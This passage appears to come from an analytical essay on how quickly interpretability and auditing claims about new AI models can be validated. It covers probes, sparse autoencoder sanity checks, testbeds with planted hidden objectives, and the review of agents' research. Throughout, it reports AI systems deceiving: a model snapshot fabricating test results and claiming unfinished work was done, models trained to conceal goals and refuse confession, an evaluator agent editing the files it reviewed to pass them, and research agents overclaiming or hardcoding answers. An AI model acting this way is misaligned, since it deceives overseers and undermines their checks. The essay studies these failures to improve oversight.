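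The old faults carried over as well. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. On the prompts from other sources, they beat a classifier that saw only the text by as little as 0.03. The probes were partly detecting the appearance of harm, which a stable AUC across versions doesn't reveal. The experiment also fed the models raw text without the usual chat formatting, so it didn't test how well the probes would work in ordinary conversations. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a team would still have to check that its old alarm threshold suits the new model.

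All of these successors shared the probe's base model. A newly pretrained model is a harder case. Tsatsos cites work on models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. A direction that detected the misbehaviour worked across models with different hidden goals if they shared a base model, but not across different base models.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to get around this by describing each activation relative to a set of reference points instead of by its raw numbers. On a benchmark of exam questions, a probe moved from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one scored an AUC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer in the other direction was close to guessing, although even a probe trained on the small model scored only 0.682. A version that doesn't depend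 on choosing a layer held up better than standard probes when the monitored models were fine-tuned on refusal data and the probes were left unchanged. A team could prepare such a probe before a new model exists, but would still need labelled examples from the new model to find out whether it worked.

### What developers report before a release

Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe interpretability work done shortly before release, often on a snapshot other than the released one. For Mythos 5.1, the company tested behaviour continuously during post-training, but all the activations it used to study the model's internals came from an early snapshot. A Claude-based agent applied a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, to flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the grouped findings.

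In one transcript, the early snapshot rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported results from test runs it had never done. The decoded activations described the passage as invented. In Anthropic's behavioural tests, the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had finished a task. The published evidence therefore covers the released model's behaviour and an earlier snapshot's internal representations during similar behaviour. It is reasonable to guess that the released model also represents its inventions as inventions, but the published evidence does not show this.

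Findings like this can appear in the summary of a release document. In one such summary, from June 2026, Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses indicated Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out. Readers who rely on such a statement need to know which checkpoint it came from.

Anthropic says the whole Mythos 5.1 alignment assessment took "many person-days of expert time", which, like a count of GPU-hours, doesn't give the elapsed time. Its description of the work on internals doesn't include the date of the early snapshot or the number of days the analysis took. No frontier developer appears to have published the delay between a checkpoint's arrival and a validated interpretability claim about it.

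The time sometimes seems too short. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, the model's deceptive behaviour rose more than it had in earlier models. According to a secondary source, allthings.how, Anthropic hadn't fully resolved this finding when it released the model, and an AI reviewer noted that the company had assembled the assessment under time pressure.

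New versions also arrive quickly. Anthropic dated its system card for Mythos 5.1 to 1 September 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November. The gaps are three and seven weeks, so a validation that takes two months may finish after users have already replaced the model it tested. The deadline can also fall before the public release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August includes a review process for models before the company uses them internally, and a claim meant to inform that decision has to be ready by then.

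## Why do testbeds with known answers take time to build?

A team can build a testbed before a new checkpoint exists, but testbeds often fail their first checks, and the team then has to repair and retrain them. Researchers accept this delay because the scores they would otherwise rely on can be high even when there is nothing to find.

### High scores for random numbers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on open Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had randomized. A random copy has learned nothing, so its features can't represent learned concepts. A language model labeled 100 features per dictionary, then used each label to judge whether the words marked in a passage were where the feature was active. In many settings, especially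 with the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained models. In a control where every word received a new random code each time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

Heap and colleagues suspect that random networks preserve structure already in the text. Features in the random copies tended to respond to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words. A label such as "the word 'secret'" can therefore be accurate without describing anything the model has learned, and it may score as well as a correct label for a concealment feature.

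In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the model. Alongside ordinary dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they trained three restricted versions. One kept its directions fixed at their random starting values. Another could rotate each direction at most 37° from its starting value. The third kept a random encoder, the part that determines when each feature is active. The scores for one layer of Gemma were as follows.

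| Dictionary | Activation variance explained | Recognising a concept from one feature | Recognising a concept from five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions within 37° of random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.5 at recognising a concept. Causal editing tests whether changing some features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language people speak there. On the label score, the 37° version reached 0.88 and the trained dictionary reached 0.90.

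No single baseline matched the trained dictionaries on every score, so Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that their baselines match them. In 30 comparisons for each measure, the trained dictionaries were significantly better every time at explaining variance, 21 times at recognising a concept from one feature and 20 times at causal editing. But the gaps are often small, and a team that looked only at its own dictionary's scores couldn't tell whether the directions meant anything. The 37° version is the clearest example. Gemma's activations have 2,304 entries, and in a space that large the chance that a given concept's direction lies within 37° of any of 73,728 random ones is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. The 37° dictionary therefore almost certainly had no direction close to the one for concealment, yet its labels scored well.

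Random baselines add little elapsed time. Each dictionary took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, and Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines with every new design, so a team with four GPUs could train all four dictionaries in about 12 hours. The baselines can reveal that a score is too easy to achieve, but to learn whether a method would find a concealment feature if the model had one, researchers need to plant a known answer.

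### Synthetic activations

The simplest testbeds with known answers use artificial activations instead of a language model's. To make them, researchers choose random directions to serve as the true features, decide how often each is active, and add up the active ones. They then train a dictionary on these activations alone and measure how closely the directions it learns match the true ones.

Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 true directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each dictionary the correct size and sparsity. When every feature was equally common, three of the four dictionary designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, with one finding 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others,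 as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. Concealment is probably rare in ordinary text, so a dictionary could easily miss it.

A team that trusted this testbed would choose TopK. But on Gemma's real activations, TopK's random baselines came about as close to the trained version as the other designs' baselines did to theirs. Korznikov and colleagues attributed TopK's earlier success to the simplified setup. The testbed's features were independent of one another, whereas real features often occur together.

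In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built larger synthetic data with correlations and a hierarchy among the features. They describe it as a lower-bound test, because a dictionary design that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. In the version with 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. TopK did best here too, so the extra realism didn't remove whatever gives it an advantage in synthetic data.

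Researchers can also use the same synthetic data to test the scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of dictionary tests. He trained 35 dictionaries on the data and added three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one made from the true directions. He also had to write synthetic versions of the tests, including some for features too rare for the dictionaries to have learned, where a good score would be suspicious. Two of the six measures proved unfit for use. On a real model, one measure's scores got worse the longer a dictionary trained. At some settings, the other ranked the synthetic dictionaries roughly in reverse order of quality.

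Chanin couldn't check the label score this way, because synthetic features have no meaning that a language model could put into words. Five runs of the label score on the same dictionary varied by only about 0.5%, but a score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Testing it against a known answer would require a testbed that uses real text.

### Networks with a known algorithm

Synthetic activations don't come from a network, so they can't test claims about how a model computes its answers. For that, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A person writes the program, for example one that computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The compiler then

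1. traces the program as a graph of operations,
2. works out which values each operation can produce,
3. translates each operation into a part of a network,
4. assigns the parts to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on,
5. joins the parts into one model, and
6. writes out the weights.

A compiled network needs no training, and its explanation is correct by construction, but it looks little like a trained network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled network's weights are zero and that its features never share dimensions. They therefore trained small ordinary transformers to work the way the compiled ones do. They matched each part of a compiled network to a part of the new one. During training, they replaced the activations of a matched pair with their values on a different input, and penalised the new network whenever the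 two networks' outputs differed.

Gupta and colleagues found a flaw in this kind of training, which earlier researchers had devised. Parts of the network with no assigned role could still affect the output, so the network might reach its answer partly by a route missing from the answer key. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty for any change in the output when they swapped one of these parts. They trained each of their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the expected result every time on held-out data.

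Training usually took 1 to 8 hours per model on one GPU. Training all 86 models in the collection would take about 4 to 29 days on one GPU, or about 8 hours on 86 GPUs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and most of the rest came from an existing set.

The finished networks still left some doubt about the planted answers. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of parts with their averages, only the parts with assigned roles mattered. When they used zeros instead, some unassigned parts mattered too. They say this may mean that the planted explanations aren't entirely true, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test. Training the networks to perfection also left them with very small gradients (the signals that show how a small change would affect the output), which may be why some methods that rely on gradients did badly. This could lead a team to reject a good method.

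Despite these faults, the collection showed a clear difference between two methods for tracing a model's computations that had looked equally good when researchers judged them against explanations worked out by people. But each network is tiny and performs one task. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders on them, because the networks have too few features for the results to mean much.

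### Models trained to hide something

The testbed closest to the concealment claim is a full-sized language model with a planted secret, such as the one Anthropic built for an auditing game in 2025. Researchers gave the model a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers, and then trained it not to admit this. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People who have learned the answer can't play again, so researchers later replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

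AuditBench extends the idea to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues built each version in five steps.

1. They wrote a description of the behaviour.
2. A language model generated the training data. In one method, it acted out the behaviour in 3,000 conversations, which they mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, it wrote 40,000 invented documents about a model with the behaviour.
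3. They trained Llama on one of the two datasets.
4. They trained it not to confess. An automated interrogator drew confessions out of a model that was playing the part, and another model rewrote the answers to remove them. Some versions of Llama learned only from the rewritten answers, and others also received the confessions as examples to avoid.
5. They tested each version on 50 scenarios that should bring out the behaviour and on 50 prompts that invite a confession.

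The first round of training is short. At eight examples per update, one pass takes 750 updates for the conversations and 5,000 for the documents, while the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries needed 3.9 million. Each update involves a much larger network, but training time probably isn't why such a testbed is slow to finish.

Some of the models were faulty even though they had passed the planned tests. Sheshadri and colleagues ran an investigating agent on the models and scanned 11,060 of its transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planned. In about a fifth, the model finished its answer and then made up the user's reply. Almost all of these transcripts came from the half of the models that had been trained with confessions as examples to avoid. In an average of 11.2% of their training examples, the model had to write the user's turn. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and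 reran all the experiments. In the worst model, the share of responses with the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

That repair meant repeating much of the project. The full comparison takes 11,648 investigations, because the agent makes 16 attempts at each of the 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools. Agents can run these investigations at the same time, but the retraining could not start until someone found the fault, and the new investigations could not start until the models were retrained.

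The way the team planted a behaviour also affected how easy it was to find. Averaged over all the tools, the agent identified the behaviour 51.3% of the time in the easiest kind of model, which learned from documents and wasn't shown confessions as examples to avoid. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that learned from conversations and were shown those examples. An error rate measured on one kind of planted behaviour can therefore be badly wrong for another. The choice of tool mattered too, as the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though for one group of models they raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 attempt in 16 to 8 in 16.

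### What agents can divide

| Testbed | Agents can divide | Has to happen in order | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic activations | Generating data, training dictionaries on it | Design the data, train, compare with the truth, revise | Which properties of real activations to imitate |
| Networks with a known algorithm | Writing programs, training one network per program | Compile, train, swap parts, fix the training method | Whether a tiny one-task network resembles a large model |
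| Models with a hidden behaviour | Generating conversations, training many versions, investigating them | Plant the behaviour, train against confession, investigate, repair, retrain | Whether a planted secret resembles one that arises by itself |

Agents make a testbed larger more easily than they make it ready sooner. Suppose the design takes $D$ days and each round of training, checking and repair takes $r$ days. A testbed that needs $n$ rounds takes

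$$D + n\,r$$

days, whether it contains one model or a thousand, if there are enough agents and chips. With two days of design and three rounds of a day and a half, that is six and a half days.

A team can reduce the number of rounds by checking its data earlier. If 11.2% of a dataset's examples are faulty, a random sample of 40 has a 99% chance of including at least one, so AuditBench might have needed one fewer round if a person or an agent had read 40 examples before training. Some steps can also overlap. The interrogator in AuditBench questioned a model that was only role-playing, so it could produce the confession data while the real models were still learning their behaviours. Training those models not to confess had to come afterwards, because it built on the finished first stage.

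Published accounts give training times for some testbeds, but apparently none gives the elapsed time from first design to finished testbed. The number of rounds is also hard to work out, because papers usually describe only the version that worked.

### Judging whether the planted answer is realistic

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), a Forethought essay, divides research on making AI systems safe into kinds that may be automated at different times. Empirical work is designing and running experiments once the aim is settled, and conceptual work is deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Today the same people usually do both, and designing benchmarks and measures is often the hardest part of an empirical project. Cotton-Barratt classes this design work as conceptual because agents could take over the rest of empirical research without being able to do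 it. Conceptual work is harder to automate because there is little reliable feedback on whether it is making progress.

Researchers need to check that a testbed contains the planted answer and that this answer resembles one ordinary training would produce. The first check has a measurable result. In InterpBench, every swap must give the expected output, and in AuditBench, the behaviour must appear more often than in the original Llama. An agent can repeat such a check until the testbed passes. The second check has no such score because researchers have no collection of naturally deceptive models with confirmed explanations to compare the planted answer with, and they would need testbeds much less if they did.

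Sheshadri and colleagues discuss this problem in their own models. They planted each behaviour with narrow training, which other researchers have found changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A secret that emerged gradually over months of varied training might leave fainter traces. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their training methods best approximates future frontier models, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted model. Agents can do much of that extra work in parallel. The variety partly makes up for the fact that nobody can yet choose the best method with confidence, but it covers only the kinds of secret that somebody thought to plant.

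Agents already do some of the design. GPT-4 wrote programs for InterpBench, and for AuditBench Claude Opus 4.1 invented the background story and about ten supporting facts for each behaviour planted through documents. People chose the behaviours and decided what would count as finding them. Cotton-Barratt argues from the kind of skill involved and doesn't measure how well agents design tests, so the essay can't show how long people will need to keep doing this part. Researchers could find out by asking agents to design testbeds and then checking whether methods that do well on them also do well on a case the agents have never seen.

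If people or agents design a poor testbed, other agents can make matters worse by optimising for it. Cotton-Barratt warns that optimising for the best available measure of alignment might produce worse systems than following researchers' best guess about how to train them. Similarly, a laboratory could end up with an interpretability method that finds planted secrets very well but finds real ones less often than the method it replaced.

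### Is a testbed a one-off cost?

Much of the work carries over from one model to the next. Synthetic activations don't depend on any language model, so a team can use the same data for years to compare dictionary designs. Tracr's compiler supplied most of InterpBench's answer keys a year and a half after it appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues planted their behaviours in a second base model, Qwen 3 14B, with the same method and data. A team could do the same for a new frontier model, repeating the training and checks but not most of the design. It would also have to remeasure the interpretability method's error rate, because a rate from Llama may not hold for the new model.

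Testbeds also become outdated when methods change. InterpBench suits methods that trace computations through a network's parts, but it came out as many researchers were turning to sparse autoencoders, which it can't usefully test. Anthropic now also describes activations in words, and a team couldn't check those descriptions on synthetic activations, for the same reason Chanin couldn't check labels. Chanin audited SAEBench about a year after its release and advised against two of its measures. He found the others noisier than researchers assume. Only 7 of the 34 measurements he examined could reliably tell four similar dictionaries apart, so a team choosing between close alternatives may already need a better benchmark.

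A testbed also becomes less reliable with heavy use, because building a tool takes many trials and each one teaches its makers something about the test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models with six of the behaviours for tuning their tools, and used less demanding substitute tests because the full investigation took too many resources to run for every design decision. Their main comparison covers all 14 behaviours, including those six, so some of the tools may look slightly better than they would on unfamiliar models. Agents that run thousands of trials could overfit much more, and some already overfitted to their benchmarks in the Anthropic experiments on training methods.

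Publishing a testbed can also make it less reliable. AuditBench's models, data and list of behaviours are public, so language models may later learn the list from their training text. An agent that has memorised the 14 behaviours could name the right one after a few questions, without any help from its interpretability tools. Haklay and colleagues had already run into a similar problem, because their agent ran on a model that remembered published explanations.

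A laboratory can keep some planted models secret and replace them regularly. With the pipeline in place, agents can write new behaviours, generate the data and train the models within one round, which takes far less work than building the first version. The laboratory can do this between releases, but it still has to check whether each new group of models hides what it should, and whether it hides anything else, before using the group to judge a method. Otherwise, it may test the method against a fault like the invented user replies.

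## How much human review do agents' claims need?

A testbed can give a team an error rate for its method, but someone still has to decide whether to believe a particular claim about the real model. Tan (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that interpretability suits research agents unusually well, because the experiments need only a model and some computing, and researchers can test many of the claims by intervening on the model. In his view, the bottleneck had moved by 2025 from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their results.

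Tan gave examples but no measurements. One agent "validated" its finding by checking whether a component appeared in the list it had started from, without running the model. Others claimed to have run ablation studies, which switch off parts of a model to see what changes, but their code contained none.

### Evidence from code review

There seem to be no published measurements of a review queue in interpretability, so the best numbers come from software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months. Total pull requests grew by a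 factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer faced about twice as many.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying the shares by the volume shows that the number of pull requests with a written human review rose by a factor of about 1.7, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The number without one roughly quadrupled. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month but silently approved twice as many as before. Careful review therefore grew with the number of reviewers and hardly at all with the amount of work.

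The company's code didn't get visibly worse. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss slow-moving problems such as code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets.

It's less clear whether an AI-written change takes more review than a human one. At this company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. He and colleagues, however, found no difference in rounds. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software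 Development?* (2026) reports that developers merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, perhaps because agents often get well-defined jobs such as updating documentation.

Interpretability has fewer safeguards against light review than software does. Automated tests catch many bad code changes, and a change that breaks something can be reversed. A false claim that a model has no concealment feature causes no immediate failure, so nobody may notice it until the model has hidden something important.

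*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Agents widen the gap by producing more work to check and by taking over the hands-on work through which people learn to recognise errors. Agents can narrow it by freeing researchers' time and by doing some of the checking. The paper recommends that companies record how researchers divide their time, and that they recheck past work to find errors that review missed.

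### How reliable agents' research is

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on the same 100 research tasks, drawn mostly from recent scientific papers in seven fields. Each agent planned the work, searched the literature, ran experiments, wrote a report and then reviewed its own report. Experts read complete records of some of the 800 runs and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. An AI judge then checked all 800 runs for these patterns.

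| Failure pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Agent finds a serious flaw in its own work but leaves the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
| Report overclaims and plays down negative results | 78.1% |
| Conclusion doesn't follow from the method | 77.5% |
| Code doesn't do what the report describes | 72.1% |
| Validation is circular or takes a shortcut | 69.0% |

Crashes and other engineering problems made up only 7.9% of the failures the judge recorded, so code that runs is weak evidence of a sound result. In one run, the task was to search for the best setting of a quantum error-correction scheme. The agent's program contained a working search, but by default it skipped the search and printed a stored answer. A reviewer would have noticed only by tracing which part of the code ran.

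These percentages depend on the judge's accuracy. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, about 85% of the failures the judge flagged matched the experts' labels, and it found about 81% of the failures the experts marked. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the labels for self-review failures, including those behind the 82.5% figure. The rates also come from agents that reviewed only their own work, and a laboratory could require more review.

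More checking doesn't necessarily turn a weak study into a good one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished conference papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU time. The papers' original authors then graded its work as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one of the agent's papers a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

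One of the questions, which was close to interpretability, was how to detect when the data fed to a model no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agent tried several signals computed from the model's internal activity, none of which worked well, and concluded that internal signals offer no advantage. The reviewer called this a "huge leap". An agent could make the same mistake when checking a model for concealment, by testing a few features and reporting that there is none.

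The agents had AI reviewers throughout. The one built into their setup never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. But it listed the serious objections among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether this reviewer would recognise a good one.

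The agents did all the engineering themselves, and Kirgis and colleagues found no attempt to hide or misrepresent results in the final papers. On five occasions a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught it each time. The study covers only two papers, partly because careful grading took experts days. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures.

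Conference review would be quicker but much less reliable. When the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

### Checking claims by rerunning the experiments

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an agent that Tan's group built to take over some of the review. Most AI reviewers read only the paper, but MechEvalAgent also runs the code. It works in five stages.

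1. It takes a plan, the code and data, a walkthrough of the code and a report. For a paper by human researchers, the plan has to come from the paper itself.
2. It compares these documents. It checks, for example, whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code carries out every step of the plan, and whether the report gives error bars.
3. It runs the code block by block and notes crashes and wrong calculations.
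4. It starts a fresh session that can't see the report and repeats the experiments from the plan and code. Another agent compares the new results with the reported ones and allows a difference of 5%.
5. It tries the finding on another model and on new data, and tries any new method on a similar task. One success on each is enough.

Stage 2 measures what the paper calls coherence, stages 3 and 4 measure reproducibility, and stage 5 measures generalizability. Each check ends in a pass or a fail. Bai and colleagues ran the whole process three times and counted a check as passed only if it passed every time.

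MechEvalAgent was tested on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Agents produced 20 of them, half by repeating published studies and half by exploring open questions, and human researchers produced the other 10. Three of the paper's authors applied the same checklists by hand, with one author reviewing each piece. Their verdicts agreed with MechEvalAgent's more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% when MechEvalAgent could read only documents, or could read the code but not run it.

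The human reviewers found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. In one case, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a simplified circuit (the components it thought responsible for a behaviour) and the full model. The rerun gave 0.72, because the original code had silently used only the first 20 examples. The human reviewer had missed this. Another report contained the claim that its results "strongly support" the hypothesis, although the circuit scored −4.2% of the full model's performance.

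The overlap gives a rough idea of how much both missed. The human reviewers found 67 of the agent's 118 failures, or 57%. If they found 57% of all failures, then there were about

$$\frac{87 \times 118}{67} \approx 153$$

in total, of which the two together found 138 and missed about 15. This assumes that every reported failure is real and that a failure which is hard for a person to spot is no harder than usual for the agent. Some failures are probably hard for both, so the true number of misses is likely to be higher. The 51 extra failures also depend on the judgement of people who built the tool. They rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but nobody independent checked them.

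MechEvalAgent missed 20 failures that people found. Finding most of them required understanding what a result meant. In one, the report presented a neuron's score of +0.13 as applying to a whole multilingual task, although it came from translation alone. Early versions of the agent sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass, even though their instructions forbade it, so the team blocked write access. The agent also sometimes ran a single function instead of the full code, and it seemed to avoid negative verdicts.

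Its test of generalizability is the weakest part. For large models, it sometimes checked only whether another model's early layers had a similar general function, which the human reviewers thought too shallow. The test also fits the concealment claim poorly, because that claim is about one checkpoint and can be true even if no other model has such a feature. The rerun is more useful here because it would reveal that a promised control with a random feature was never run, though it couldn't show whether "concealment" is the right name for what the feature does.

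The human reviewers took 2.2 hours per piece on average, from 1.0 hour for repeats of published studies to 3.35 hours for work by human researchers. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes on agents' work and about an hour on human researchers' work. Much of a reviewer's time therefore goes to rerunning things, which agents can do in parallel. A person would still have to judge what the results mean. Tan said in his talk that nobody yet knows how to evaluate an evaluator like MechEvalAgent.

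### Does human effort have to grow with the work?

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses a simple model to argue that better agents reduce the amount of human effort a task needs, but that the effort still grows in proportion to the task. The model treats a task as $E$ separate decisions. A share $\nu$ of them is novel, which means that the agent can't tell from what it already knows what the person would want. People specify those decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide up the work. Total human effort is then

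$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

where $c_v$, $c_c$ and $c_d$ are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up.

Liang simulates two agents on tasks in which 30% of decisions are novel, counting the effort of specifying one decision as 1 unit.

| Human effort per decision | Weaker agent | More capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying novel decisions | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Checking | 0.05 | 0.02 |
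| Correcting errors | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.84 | 0.36 |

A task of 1,000 decisions takes about 840 units of human effort with the weaker agent and 360 with the better one, and both figures double for 2,000 decisions. Even an agent that made no mistakes and needed no checking would leave 300 units of human effort per 1,000 decisions. Liang compares this to Amdahl's law, since the novel share limits the savings just as the serial share limits the speedup.

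The simulation can't be evidence for the conclusion, because the conclusion follows from its assumptions. If each decision takes a fixed amount of human effort on average, total effort must grow in proportion to the number of decisions. Liang acknowledges this and lists what would make each assumption false.

| Assumption | What would make it false | Effect on human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are independent | One instruction settles many decisions | Much lower, but still grows almost as fast as the task |
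| Each decision is either novel or routine | The agent gets some novel decisions partly right | Lower, but still proportional |
| Checking requires a person to inspect the output | Tests or proofs check it | Checking stops growing with the task, specifying doesn't |
| People know what they want at the start | They work it out along the way | People have to be more involved |
| The agent doesn't learn during the task | It picks up what the person wants as it works | Could grow only with the logarithm of the task's size |

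He considers learning during the task the most likely way for the model to fail, but checking may be a weaker point than he allows. He argues that a person can learn how far to trust an agent only through experience, and that the experience needed also grows with the task. But if a reviewer takes 100 claims at random from a large batch and they all hold up, the batch's error rate is probably below 3%, whether it contains 1,000 claims or 100,000.

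Reviewing a sample of claims works when a few errors are acceptable, as in labelling every feature in a dictionary. It helps less when a release decision depends on one claim, because a low average error rate doesn't show that this claim is sound. The claims people rely on most are also likely to be unusual, so the average is even weaker evidence about them.

### Scoring methods instead of claims

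A more ambitious way to remove the reviewer is to check interpretability methods automatically by how well they help predict a model's behaviour, so that nobody has to approve each claim. This requires a supply of questions about the model that take a lot of computation to answer by running it, but whose answers are easy to score. Examples are how well the model would do on a task with the best prompt an exhaustive search could find, and which of a thousand training examples would improve it most. The true answers have to be computed only once, and a program can then score any number of predictions against them.

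In the protocol, a research agent uses some of the questions to invent an interpretability method. The method analyses the target model once, without access to the questions that will follow, much as a team trains a dictionary before it knows which features it will need. A second agent then answers a different group of questions twice, once with the method's analysis and once without it. The method's score is the improvement in accuracy plus the reduction in computation, averaged over the questions. The research agent learns from the score and tries again.

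About 25 kinds of question might be enough to split between inventing methods, scoring them and a final test. The questions needn't concern safety, and an unhelpful one only slows the search. Like a testbed, the protocol is open to overfitting and to the kind of cheating that Anthropic's agents tried, so the final test has to use questions that weren't used for scoring.

Agents could run such a search day and night, with people needed mainly to design the questions. However, it is a design and not a reported experiment, and some of the claims that matter most lie outside it:

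- Claims that need a language model as judge. To find inputs that make a model behave badly, something has to decide what counts as bad, and a long search would learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.
- Claims about long-term goals. If a model plans over a period ten times longer than any of the scored questions, a method that does well on those questions may not find the plan.
- Claims about concepts nobody has defined precisely, such as power-seeking. Without a definition there is no answer to score against.

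A method that predicts a model's best possible performance may also help with some safety questions, such as distinguishing deliberate underperformance from ordinary failure, because both tasks depend on knowing what the model can do.

The concealment claim falls mostly outside the protocol, because only a testbed has known answers. A high score on a testbed is a reason to trust the method, but a person still has to decide whether to trust it on the real model and its kind of secret. A method can also make good predictions without producing anything a person could understand, and it would then help little with a claim about what a feature represents.

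### Fifty claims a week

If, as before, agents produce 50 claims a week and reviewers clear 10, then after ten weeks 400 claims are waiting, and a new one will wait 40 weeks. If the laboratory adds an automatic check that rejects 70% of claims before a person sees them, 15 a week reach the reviewers, the backlog after ten weeks is 50, and a new claim waits 5 weeks.

The shorter queue doesn't show whether the check separates sound claims from unsound ones. Suppose that 20 of the 50 claims are sound. A useful check might pass 12 sound claims and 3 unsound ones. A check that rejects claims at random could leave the same backlog while passing about 6 sound claims and 9 unsound ones.

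| After ten weeks | No check | Useful check | Random check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims waiting | 400 | 50 | 50 |
| Sound claims validated | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Sound claims rejected unread | 0 | 80 | 140 |

The useful check doubles the number of sound claims that reviewers validate, even though it rejects 80 sound ones. That is worthwhile if the claims are interchangeable, but not if a rejected claim was the only warning that a model conceals things. A laboratory might therefore send every claim about concealment to a person, regardless of the check's result.

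The check also has to become stricter as agents produce more claims. To keep the queue from growing, it has to reject 80% of claims at 50 a week, 90% at 100 a week and 99% at 1,000 a week. If the share of sound claims stays at 40%, even a perfect check would pass 20 claims a week at the current rate, twice as many as the reviewers can handle. The only remedies then are more reviewers, faster review or fewer claims.

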